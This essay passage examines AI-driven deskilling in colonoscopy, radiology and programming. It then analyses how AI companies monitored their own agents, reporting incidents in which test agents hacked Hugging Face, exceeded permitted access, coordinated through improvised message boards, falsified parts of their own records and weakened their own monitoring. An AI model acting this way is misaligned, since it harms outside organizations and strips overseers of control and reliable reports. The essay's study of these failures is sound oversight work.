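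*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the study. Four Polish centres had introduced computer-aided detection, but their doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the centres introduced the AI with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found an adenoma in 28.4% of the unaided colonoscopies before the AI was introduced (226 of 795) and in 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648).

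The 95% confidence interval for this fall of six percentage points runs from 1.6 to 10.5, so the true effect could be slight or very large. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower. But the study used past records and had no comparison group of clinics without AI, so other changes between the two periods could have contributed to the fall.

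Detection may have fallen because the doctors were seeing different patients. In the Norwegian trial reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 56% of patients under surveillance after earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 30% of patients with symptoms. If detection in Poland differed by about as much, the share of patients with symptoms would have to rise by about 22 percentage points, and the share under surveillance fall by the same amount, to produce a six-point fall in detection. So large a shift seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the fall.

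Workload is harder to rule out. In the later period, the doctors were doing colonoscopies with AI in addition to the 648 without it. If the clinics had also become busier, tired or hurried doctors might have missed more adenomas whether or not they had come to rely on the AI. A comparison with equally busy clinics that had no AI would help to separate the two causes and would also account for seasonal changes.

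Other researchers have disputed the claim that AI caused the fall, and the published paper now carries a correction that restores a factor missing from the analysis. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) therefore treats the study as one piece of evidence among several, which I think is about right. The doctors probably did find fewer adenomas without AI than they had before, but the study cannot show that using AI was the reason.

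### No clear decline in Norway

Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, done first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that Norway's national registry uses in place of the adenoma rate.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
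| Six with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, and neither group was significantly worse after losing it than before using it. The trial is the closest thing to a replication of the Polish study, but it does not rule out a decline. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows for a fall from 28% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors did only 476 colonoscopies in the last phase, so by a rough calculation the trial had little better than an even chance of detecting a six-point change. They also had about 17 months between the first and last phases to improve with practice, which could have hidden a loss.

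The two studies also differed in when they measured doctors' unaided work. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI. They cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when the AI was on. A doctor used to waiting for the AI to draw a box might keep searching less widely when it is off, then recover the old habit after a few weeks. That would be a change in attention, and neither study tested whether the doctors had become worse at recognizing an adenoma they were looking at.

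Another explanation is that the experienced Norwegians never relied on the AI, so they had little reason to lose skill because of it. The AI did not improve their results, and some doctors found its sound signal disturbing.

Other studies don't settle the question. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, but the study covered three years, long enough for ordinary improvement to mask a loss. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that training with AI improved trainees' later colonoscopies. They studied only six doctors, so differences in individual talent could account for much of the result.

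### Radiologists who receive wrong advice

In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Bauer cites, radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. If the AI were wrong on one mammogram in ten, these readers would get about

0.9 × 79.7% + 0.1 × 19.8% ≈ 74%

right overall. A reader who could get 80% right alone would do better without that AI, while one who could get only 65% right would do better with it.

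This is automation bias, much like that of Skitka's students. It does not show deskilling, because a radiologist who accepts a wrong suggestion may still read as well as ever without AI. But it limits how far a hospital can rely on an inexperienced radiologist to catch the AI's mistakes.

### Learning a new programming library

Colonoscopy research examines whether experts lose a skill they already have, while Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied whether people who work with AI acquire a skill at all. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses its title to mean failing to acquire the skill.

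The researchers recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that helps a program do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program ran, and code that fetched records and handled missing ones. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could write complete, correct answers. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on how Trio works, what pieces of code do and why faulty code fails.

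According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, people who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and people who had not averaged 67%. Shen and Tamkin report a smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, which is still sizeable. The AI group finished only about two minutes faster on average, which could easily be chance, but everyone in it completed the second task, while four of the 26 people without AI did not.

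The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. People without AI made more mistakes during the tasks and had to work out what had gone wrong. Shen and Tamkin think this is how those people learned, which fits Bainbridge's account of how operators learn a process.

Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 reported at least seven years of coding. At every level of experience, participants who worked without AI scored higher on average than those who used it.

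Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings to see how people used the assistant, and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
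| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 33%, while the twelve in the bottom three averaged about 69%, slightly more than the people who had no AI. The two who asked questions afterwards had started the same way as those who let the assistant write everything, and spent only four or five minutes longer on the tasks.

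This is encouraging, but the groups are very small and the researchers did not assign people to them. People who already partly understood the subject may have been more likely to ask about concepts, and they would probably have scored well anyway. To find out whether the questions themselves help, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to ask them.

The trial shows that people understood less of what they had just built. It does not show how long the difference lasts, because the quiz came straight after the tasks. The trial also used a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, now an old model. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss with newer tools that write code without people having to write questions, but they did not test this.

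Field evidence on learning is weaker. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that newer cohorts practise in a different style from older ones, and the difference is consistent with AI help. Its tests rule out some other explanations but do not establish that AI caused the change.

### Twice as much code at one company

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests they completed. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it goes in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

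The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI probably did not cause the whole increase, because developers chose when to start using it and early adopters were already more productive than their colleagues. When the researchers compared developers with their own earlier output and allowed for changes across the company, they estimated that developers produced about 1.46 times as many pull requests with AI.

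Human review did not keep up. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that automated reviewers covered rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%.

These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests more than tripled. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were 310 by the end, and the number with no human review rose about ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. People commented on more pull requests, about 65, up from 39, but the AI produced new code much faster than reviewers increased their effort.

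Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of fixes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that these measures miss many defects and give little indication of how hard the code will be to maintain.

The study did not measure whether engineers understood the changes they approved, either. An engineer who approves a change without comment may have read all of it or none of it. Code review also spreads knowledge among colleagues, much as the talk on a carrier's circuits does. When an automated reviewer takes over, it may catch the same errors, but no second engineer learns what changed, so some loss of shared understanding seems likely. Confirming this would require asking engineers to explain code they had recently approved.

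### How much work do people need to keep?

Bauer gives a formula, which he credits to Singh and colleagues, for the minimum share of work that people must do themselves to keep their skill constant. He is interested in whether clients can tell if a professional could still cope when the AI fails.

Suppose people work through a share *h* of cases themselves and leave the rest to the AI. The AI fails on a share π of cases, and people learn an amount φ from each failure they work through, so they gain φπ*h*. Skill erodes at a rate γ on the work they leave to the AI, so they lose γ(1 − *h*). Their skill holds steady when the gain equals the loss:

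φπ*h* = γ(1 − *h*), which gives *h* = γ/(φπ + γ).

Take γ = 0.02 and φ = 0.2. If the AI fails on 10% of cases, people need to work through

0.02/(0.2 × 0.10 + 0.02) = 50%

of the cases. If it fails on only 1%, they need

0.02/(0.2 × 0.01 + 0.02) ≈ 91%.

A better AI therefore requires people to do more of the work, because it gives them fewer failures to learn from. This resembles Bainbridge's last irony, about training. Using values he chose himself, Bauer gets 75% for software and 92% for radiology. These are rough estimates, not measurements, and he based the erosion rate for radiology partly on the disputed colonoscopy study.

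The striking result depends on people learning only from the AI's failures, which I find hard to accept. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the programmers without AI learned Trio from their own mistakes. A doctor who examines a bowel herself gets the same practice whether or not an AI would have missed the polyp.

Bauer tests this assumption by letting people also learn from checking correct AI output, at a fraction κ of the rate at which they learn from failures. The formula becomes

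*h* = γ/(φ[κ + π(1 − κ)] + γ).

With the same γ and φ, even a little learning from correct cases makes a large difference.

| Learning from a correct case, compared with a failure (κ) | Share needed if the AI fails on 10% | Share needed if it fails on 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 91% |
| One tenth as much | 34% | 48% |
| Half as much | 15% | 17% |
| The same | 9% | 9% |

The required share still rises as the AI improves in every row but the last, though the rise in the third row is too small to matter much. Bauer thinks κ is probably low and cites the mammogram experiment, but that experiment measured how people judged cases when given wrong advice, not what they learned from checking correct advice. A better argument for his view is that the AI may fail on the unusual cases, which teach people most about what to do when it fails. He rightly calls κ the most valuable quantity to measure.

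The formula is also based on the assumption that skill should stay constant. If an AI's failure rate drops from 10% to 1%, people need their fallback skill a tenth as often, so an organization might reasonably accept some decline in that skill, unless the remaining failures are the most dangerous ones.

### Working without AI

The Polish result suggests that regularly doing some work without AI, as Bainbridge proposed for plant operators, may not be enough. Those doctors were already doing many colonoscopies without AI between the assisted ones, and they found fewer adenomas in the unassisted ones than before. The Norwegian doctors stopped using AI altogether in the last phase and did about as well as before. People may need several weeks without AI, rather than an occasional case, to recover their old habits, but the two studies differ in so many other ways that they support this only weakly.

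Working without AI also has a drawback. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in about eight more patients in every 100 when they had AI, so they would miss polyps in some patients when practicing without it. Experienced doctors would miss few, if any, more polyps without AI, because it did not help them.

Organizations would also have to check that people worked without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's early pilots, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after an explicit warning. The researchers solved this with screen recordings, which employees might reasonably resent.

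Practicing without AI preserves only general skill. A programmer who codes by hand every Friday may remain good at finding errors, but will not learn what the AI changed in the company's software from Monday to Thursday. Someone has to read and understand those changes to keep up with them.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose a way to check whether people understand the work they do with AI. An independent auditor picks a piece of work and asks the people responsible to explain it without AI, much as a student defends a thesis. If they can't, they must stop developing it until they can. The proposal is aimed at companies that build advanced AI, but a hospital or bank could do something similar. Bodkin and colleagues have not tested the audits, but they expect people to study their work more carefully if they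 might have to explain it, which is plausible.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Another remedy is for people to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This gives them practice on every case and keeps the two judgements independent. Suppose an AI misses 10 tumours in 100 and a radiologist working alone misses 20. If their misses are independent, together they will miss only 2. But if she sees the AI's result first, and accepts it eight times out of ten when it flags nothing, together they will miss at least 8.

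The benefit depends on what happens when the radiologist and the AI disagree. A radiologist who always defers to the AI will still miss 10. If the department investigates everything either of them flags, it will also send more healthy patients for further tests. Writing down an answer first does not stop people from dropping it, but it leaves a record that they changed their minds.

This order of work suits X-rays, which stay still, better than colonoscopy, where the AI draws its box while the doctor is searching. A doctor could inspect each stretch of bowel with the AI off and then on, but this might nearly double the withdrawal time, which is typically nine or ten minutes. The AI could also wait a few seconds before drawing its box. Programmers could similarly sketch a solution before asking for code. The seven people in Shen and Tamkin's trial who asked only about concepts did something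 close to this, and they were among the faster users of AI.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what a system can and cannot do, though Bodkin and colleagues point out that the Act does not clearly specify how much they must understand. Under the article, overseers should also be able to remain aware of automation bias and to disregard or override the system's output.

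These duties do not apply yet. A law that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, which generally include medical devices. An ordinary coding assistant falls into neither group, so Article 14 would not have applied to the software company's thinning reviews.

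The duty is useful, since nobody can override a system that gives them no way to do so. But awareness of automation bias is a weak protection, because explaining it to Skitka's students prevented only some of their errors. The article also does not require anyone to test whether overseers can still do the work without the system, so a hospital could comply fully and never learn that its doctors' unaided detection had dropped by six points.

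A hospital could find out by recording whether each colonoscopy used AI and following the unaided detection rate over time. It would have to pool its doctors' results, because a 28% rate measured over 100 colonoscopies has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

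## AI companies that monitor their own agents

A hospital can measure its doctors' unaided work because somebody recorded each examination, but AI companies have sometimes struggled to find out what their own systems did. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, running programs and using other software, often for hours without a person following each step. In 2026, agents at several companies broke into other organizations' computers during internal tests, and OpenAI did not connect the best-known attack to its own agents until a week after the attack ended.

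The time between an event and the operator's learning of it is a rough measure of sensitivity to operations.

### How long the companies took to find out

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that between July 11 and July 13 the agents in these tests compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

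On July 19, an alert about agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems started the investigation that led back to Hugging Face, though this activity was not part of the attack. On July 20, the investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them, which it had already done while responding to its own break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail because it was how OpenAI learned it was responsible.

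| What the agents did | When | When the company knew | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 11–13 | July 20 | Nine days from the start |
| Opened Medicare files (OpenAI) | June 18 | August | At least six weeks |
| Breached outside organizations (Anthropic) | From April | By July 30, when it disclosed the breaches | Up to four months |
| Weakened internal monitoring (OpenAI) | October 3 and 6 | The same days | Less than a day |

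The Anthropic delay is an upper limit on how long the company took to notice the breach, since a company can know about a breach for weeks before announcing it. OpenAI may have done this in another case. Fortune (2026) reports that moderators of a German wiki were deleting pages made by OpenAI's agents in June, but the public learned of the activity only when outside researchers described it in September. The researchers found that the activity had stopped abruptly after people linked to OpenAI visited the site, and inferred that employees had noticed and shut the agents down.

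The October delays come from a Japanese report, Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化* (2026). Both cases involved internal coding agents, which OpenAI had monitored more closely than its research tests even before July. The large apparent improvement therefore doesn't show that OpenAI would now notice an attack like the one on Hugging Face within a day.

The table also leaves out anything that nobody has found or disclosed. California sued OpenAI on November 16, and KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had made only 27 of these cases public. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every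 major AI company has identified. No court has tested the state's claims yet, and the total doesn't measure how serious each case was. If the state's figures are right, the public record covers about a third of the cases, and the cases a company chooses to publish may not be typical of the rest.

### Three warnings before the attack

People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before July 11. In May, agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving notes for one another on an internal service, which became an improvised message board. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the board and other agents reaching the internet without permission.

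On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test and found that the agents were using the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the service and took it down. On July 5, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service, so they rebuilt it and fixed the weaknesses they had found. The tests resumed on July 7. The rebuild also cleared the message board, according to OpenAI's shorter account of the incident, but agents had set up a new one by the next day.

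OpenAI's responders found the message board on June 27, but OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or what the agents' communication meant. As at Cerro Grande, each group knew only part of the situation, and the company failed to combine what they knew.

The on-call staff understandably let the test continue, because agents in a test of hacking skill are supposed to do things that look like hacking, and so the test seemed to explain the alert. But stopping it would only have delayed OpenAI's work. Stopping an internal test, like stopping a landing on a carrier, is nearly always the safer choice. An on-call engineer with the deck sailor's authority to call a halt, and the same protection from punishment, would have had little reason to wait for proof.

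The account of who knew what comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the incident for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and looked mainly at what the agents did between July 7 and July 13. OpenAI's own investigation was outside their scope, and they did not check the claims in its report. Much of that report is unflattering to OpenAI, which makes it more believable, but no independent investigator has established why three warnings had so little effect.

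### What differs from a control room

A control-room operator may have to watch hundreds of readings, but engineers chose those readings and know how they should relate to one another. The July tests launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and that about 700 joined the attack.

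That is roughly nine messages a minute, day and night. At fifteen seconds each, one person would need about 290 hours, or more than seven working weeks, to read them all. The investigators had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They estimate that they used about $400,000 of computing credits, provided by OpenAI, to investigate mostly a single week.

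The agents also moved faster than the people responding to them. On July 19, the first alert came at 12:03 p.m. UTC. By 2:43 p.m., agents were reading 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's systems. Responders began stopping the tests at 5:37 p.m., more than five and a half hours after the alert. Refineries have automatic shutdowns for faults that can develop faster than that.

A carrier crew can piece together the state of the whole operation by talking, because each part of it is known to someone in the crew. When thousands of agents work in parallel, there may be parts of the operation that no person has ever known, and people have to reconstruct them from records, which can be misleading. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions.

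One remedy for the feed tank, comparing the flow in with the flow out, has an equivalent for AI agents. An agent in an isolated test should exchange nothing with the internet or with other agents, so a program can flag any such traffic without having to interpret the agent's work. This check is much less useful when an agent is allowed to use the internet and misuses it.

### How many reviewers would it take?

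Anthropic has reported about 30,000 agents running at once on one platform. Suppose an automatic system flags something in each agent's work once every ten hours, and a person needs five minutes to review each flag. That makes 3,000 flags an hour, and the work requires

3,000 × 5/60 = 250 reviewers

on duty at every moment. To cover all 168 hours of the week with people who work 40, the company would need 1,050 reviewers, before allowing for holidays. The flag rate and the review time are invented, and five minutes is probably optimistic for a long transcript.

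A large company could afford this but would find it hard to keep the reviewers attentive. Suppose one flag in 1,000 reveals a real problem. A reviewer who handles twelve flags an hour will meet a real problem about once every 83 hours, or every two working weeks. Even if the reviewers missed only a quarter of the real problems, they would miss 18 a day. Mackworth's observers missed roughly that share with far more frequent signals.

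Dividing the work among 250 people also means that each reviewer sees only a small part of what the agents are doing. If each of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face had produced one flag, each reviewer would have seen about three of them, mixed in with hundreds of others. Three odd transcripts might not look like an organized attack. A company would need software to group flags that involve the same service or outside target, and someone to review the groups.

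For an attack this large, people could also have done without flags and read a random sample. If they read the transcripts of 1% of the agents, the chance of including at least one of the 700 attackers would be

1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 99.9%,

and on average the sample would include seven. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Fortune (2026) that analysing agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring". He has a point, at least for an attack involving hundreds of agents. But a sample of 1% has only a 1% chance of catching a single agent, which may be how the Medicare files case escaped notice for so long. The readers would also have to recognize the problem when they saw it, and the June responders saw the message board without recognizing how serious it was.

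### Dietterich's three proposals

In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argued that where mistakes by such systems could be catastrophic, the people and the AI together must work as an HRO. In his version of sensitivity to operations, a small group with deep situational awareness constantly checks whether the system's behavior results from its known inputs or from something else. The on-call staff faced that question on June 27, and they seem to have concluded too quickly that the behavior came from the known input, which was the test itself.

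Dietterich wanted human–AI teams to have the five traits of high reliability organizations. The AI systems would watch themselves, their human colleagues and their surroundings for anomalies and near misses. People would be able to understand the systems and predict their behavior, and the systems would know who is good at what, so that they could send each problem to the right person. This last ability might have helped OpenAI. A system that sent the June alert to the team that had seen the board in May would have given that team both pieces of information two weeks before the attack.

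The agents that attacked Hugging Face had some of the habits of a good aircraft carrier crew: they communicated constantly, shared what they learned and divided up the work. Their shared picture of the operation was probably better than anyone's at OpenAI. The five traits of high reliability organizations describe how well a group pursues its aim, so giving them to agents helps only if the agents' aim is acceptable. Leveson made a similar point when she distinguished reliability from safety. Dietterich's demand for predictable systems partly addresses this problem, but it is also the hardest demand to meet.

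Dietterich argues that AI should not be deployed where the organization around it cannot be reliable. In 15 deployments at public events, the South Wales police's face recognition system found 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms, so 91.3% of its alarms were wrong. He thought the police could still use it safely if staff checked every alarm and looked for patterns in the errors. But an American officer with face recognition in a body camera, facing someone who might be armed, would have no chance to check an alarm, and Dietterich could not imagine an organization that would solve this problem.

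This is the most usable of his proposals, because a manager can ask in advance who will check the machine and how long they will have. It has two weaknesses when applied to AI companies. Dietterich wrote about deployment, while the July attack came from an internal test of a model that OpenAI did not intend to release. A company needs such tests to learn whether a model is safe to deploy, so the rule would also have to cover testing conditions. The company also judges its own reliability, which it has a commercial reason to overrate. OpenAI announced a pause in training and evaluating its most advanced models on September 25, but California says the work had resumed by October 1. Less than a week might be enough to fix a specific fault, but it seems short for deciding whether an organization is fit to continue.

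Dietterich expected that AI would become able to detect overconfidence, complacency, reduced attention and hubris in the people running a system, and argued that it should then have the power to halt operations.

Parts of this are practical, since software could detect that staff are closing alerts within seconds, or that three incidents in six weeks involved the same service. Hubris is much harder to measure, and Dietterich offered no evidence that a machine could do it. Employees who know software is rating their attitude may stop reporting mistakes, which would damage the preoccupation with failure that the system is supposed to protect. California already accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

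The power to halt operations is easier to defend where stopping does little harm. If software checked a laboratory every hour and wrongly called a halt once in 1,000 checks, it would stop the work needlessly about nine times a year. An AI company could tolerate that in its tests, but a hospital or an electricity grid could not. OpenAI is building a modest version of such a system, which would automatically end a test if the people it pages do not respond within a short time. The system would not have to judge anyone's character, and people could still decide when to restart.

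### AI systems as monitors

The main argument for having AI monitor the agents is volume. OpenAI describes AI reviewers that diagnose problems, including some that users seemed not to notice, across millions of conversations in several languages, which is more than any group of people could read. An automatic monitor also isn't subject to the vigilance decrement, so it can apply the same test at any hour.

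OpenAI also claims that if its current monitoring had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitor reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, along with its actions. The claim is plausible but comes from hindsight, since OpenAI improved the system after studying this incident. It also covers only when the page would have gone out, not whether people would have acted on it. A monitoring tool did alert people on June 27, two weeks before the attack, and they decided to let the test continue.

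*Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's documentation for its monitor, tells developers that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work, and advises them to keep human approval for consequential actions. The monitor also works asynchronously, so an agent may finish an action before the monitor has reviewed it. If the monitor and the agents are similar models, they may misread a situation in the same way, which makes the check much less independent.

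A company also has to notice when the monitor stops working. Bainbridge raised this problem when she suggested alarms on alarms. In October 2026, agents doing routine coding work at OpenAI twice weakened their own monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). If a broken monitor sends no alerts, it looks the same as a working one when all is well, so people who trust it have no obvious reason to check.

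A partial remedy is to have each monitor send a regular signal that it is working, and to stop the agents when the signal fails. Mynavi News reports that OpenAI is developing a similar system that would automatically end work that lacks the required monitoring. A company can also test its monitors by planting known examples of misbehavior. If a monitor normally catches 18 out of 20 and one day catches only 12, somebody should find out why. But planted examples cannot show whether a monitor would recognize misbehavior that nobody has thought of. Until May, apparently nobody had thought of agents passing notes through an internal service.

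Automated monitoring therefore seems unavoidable at this scale, but it leaves people with a job much like that of Bainbridge's operators. They supervise the monitor and judge the cases it can't resolve. They will do this better if they regularly read some of the agents' work themselves, including work the monitor did not flag.

### Can software be sensitive to operations?

Some developers now use the language of high reliability to describe software alone. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that breaks a task into small steps, has several AI models do each step separately and takes the majority answer. The design addresses a real problem, because an agent that gets 99% of its steps right will complete a 100-step task without an error only 36.6% of the time.

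Suppose five models each make a mistake on 5% of steps. The majority is wrong only if at least three of them err, which happens with a probability of at most

10(0.05)³(0.95)² + 5(0.05)⁴(0.95) + (0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.0012,

or about 0.12%. Like the carrier example, this calculation requires the mistakes to be independent. If all five models share the same misconception on just one step in 200, the error rate cannot fall below 0.5%, more than four times as high. Patel and colleagues state independence as an assumption and also analyse what happens without it. They propose using models from different developers, which should help, although models trained on much of the same text may still share some mistakes.

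Patel and colleagues quote Weick and Sutcliffe's remark that errors occur in an HRO but don't disable it. They take redundancy and cross-checking from HRO theory, which is a fair use of part of it. Their design also includes distributed state management, which in software generally means keeping a consistent record of which steps have finished and what they produced. It is unclear whether such a component counts as sensitivity to operations.

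The record meets two of the three requirements fairly well. It is current, probably more so than any person's picture, and it combines information from many agents. But it contains only what its designers decided to record. In July, a perfect record of this kind could have shown thousands of agents working on their assigned tests, with no entry for a message board that nobody had planned. People on a carrier listen for what doesn't fit, but someone reading a list of completed steps can't tell from it that something is missing.

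The name also matters because a company that believes it has bought sensitivity to operations may see less need for people who understand what its agents are doing. "State tracking" describes the component accurately. "Sensitivity to operations" would be a more reasonable name for a system that predicted how the agents should behave, detected when they behaved differently and reported the discrepancy to someone who could act on it. Even then, the trait would belong to the software and that person together, since an accurate warning achieves nothing if the person who receives it lets the test continue.

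### What the companies changed

On July 20, OpenAI shut down the test involved in the attack, and on July 25 it stopped all work with the main model responsible. In its August report, the company announced the same basic monitoring across all research environments, and monitoring of models' reasoning during training and evaluation as well as coding. It also plans to specify which teams must join the response to an incident and who has the authority to stop the work. This change is the most relevant to the failures in May and June, when the information existed but did not reach the right people.

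The most concrete change is a time limit. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. The staff who are paged are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If these limits had applied to the July 19 alert, the tests would have stopped by about 1:03 p.m., an hour and forty minutes before agents began reading the stored secrets. The rule reverses the burden of proof, since responders now need a reason to continue. It would probably have helped less on June 27, when staff apparently concluded that the alert was part of the test.

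On September 16, OpenAI published six more reports of unexpected behavior together with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how it will track, investigate and disclose such cases. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing a new process for employees to report safety problems internally. In *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, Ghaffary (2026) reports that OpenAI promised additional reviews and stricter safety requirements after the October cases, but said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation" for the agents' behavior.

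Anthropic and Meta both said after the July attack that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). KPBS reports that major AI companies have since signed a nonbinding White House agreement to develop AI responsibly.

METR has called for independent investigators to trace the root causes of such incidents and assess whether a company's planned fixes would address them. The Decoder reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months. In November, OpenAI began a pilot that gives METR, Apollo Research and two other organizations access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. Inc. Russia reports that Apollo will look for signs of sabotage by the models but can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold some material. People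 with this access could discover things that OpenAI's staff have stopped noticing. But studying an agreed list of models would not have led anyone to the German wiki, where volunteer moderators were deleting the agents' pages in June.
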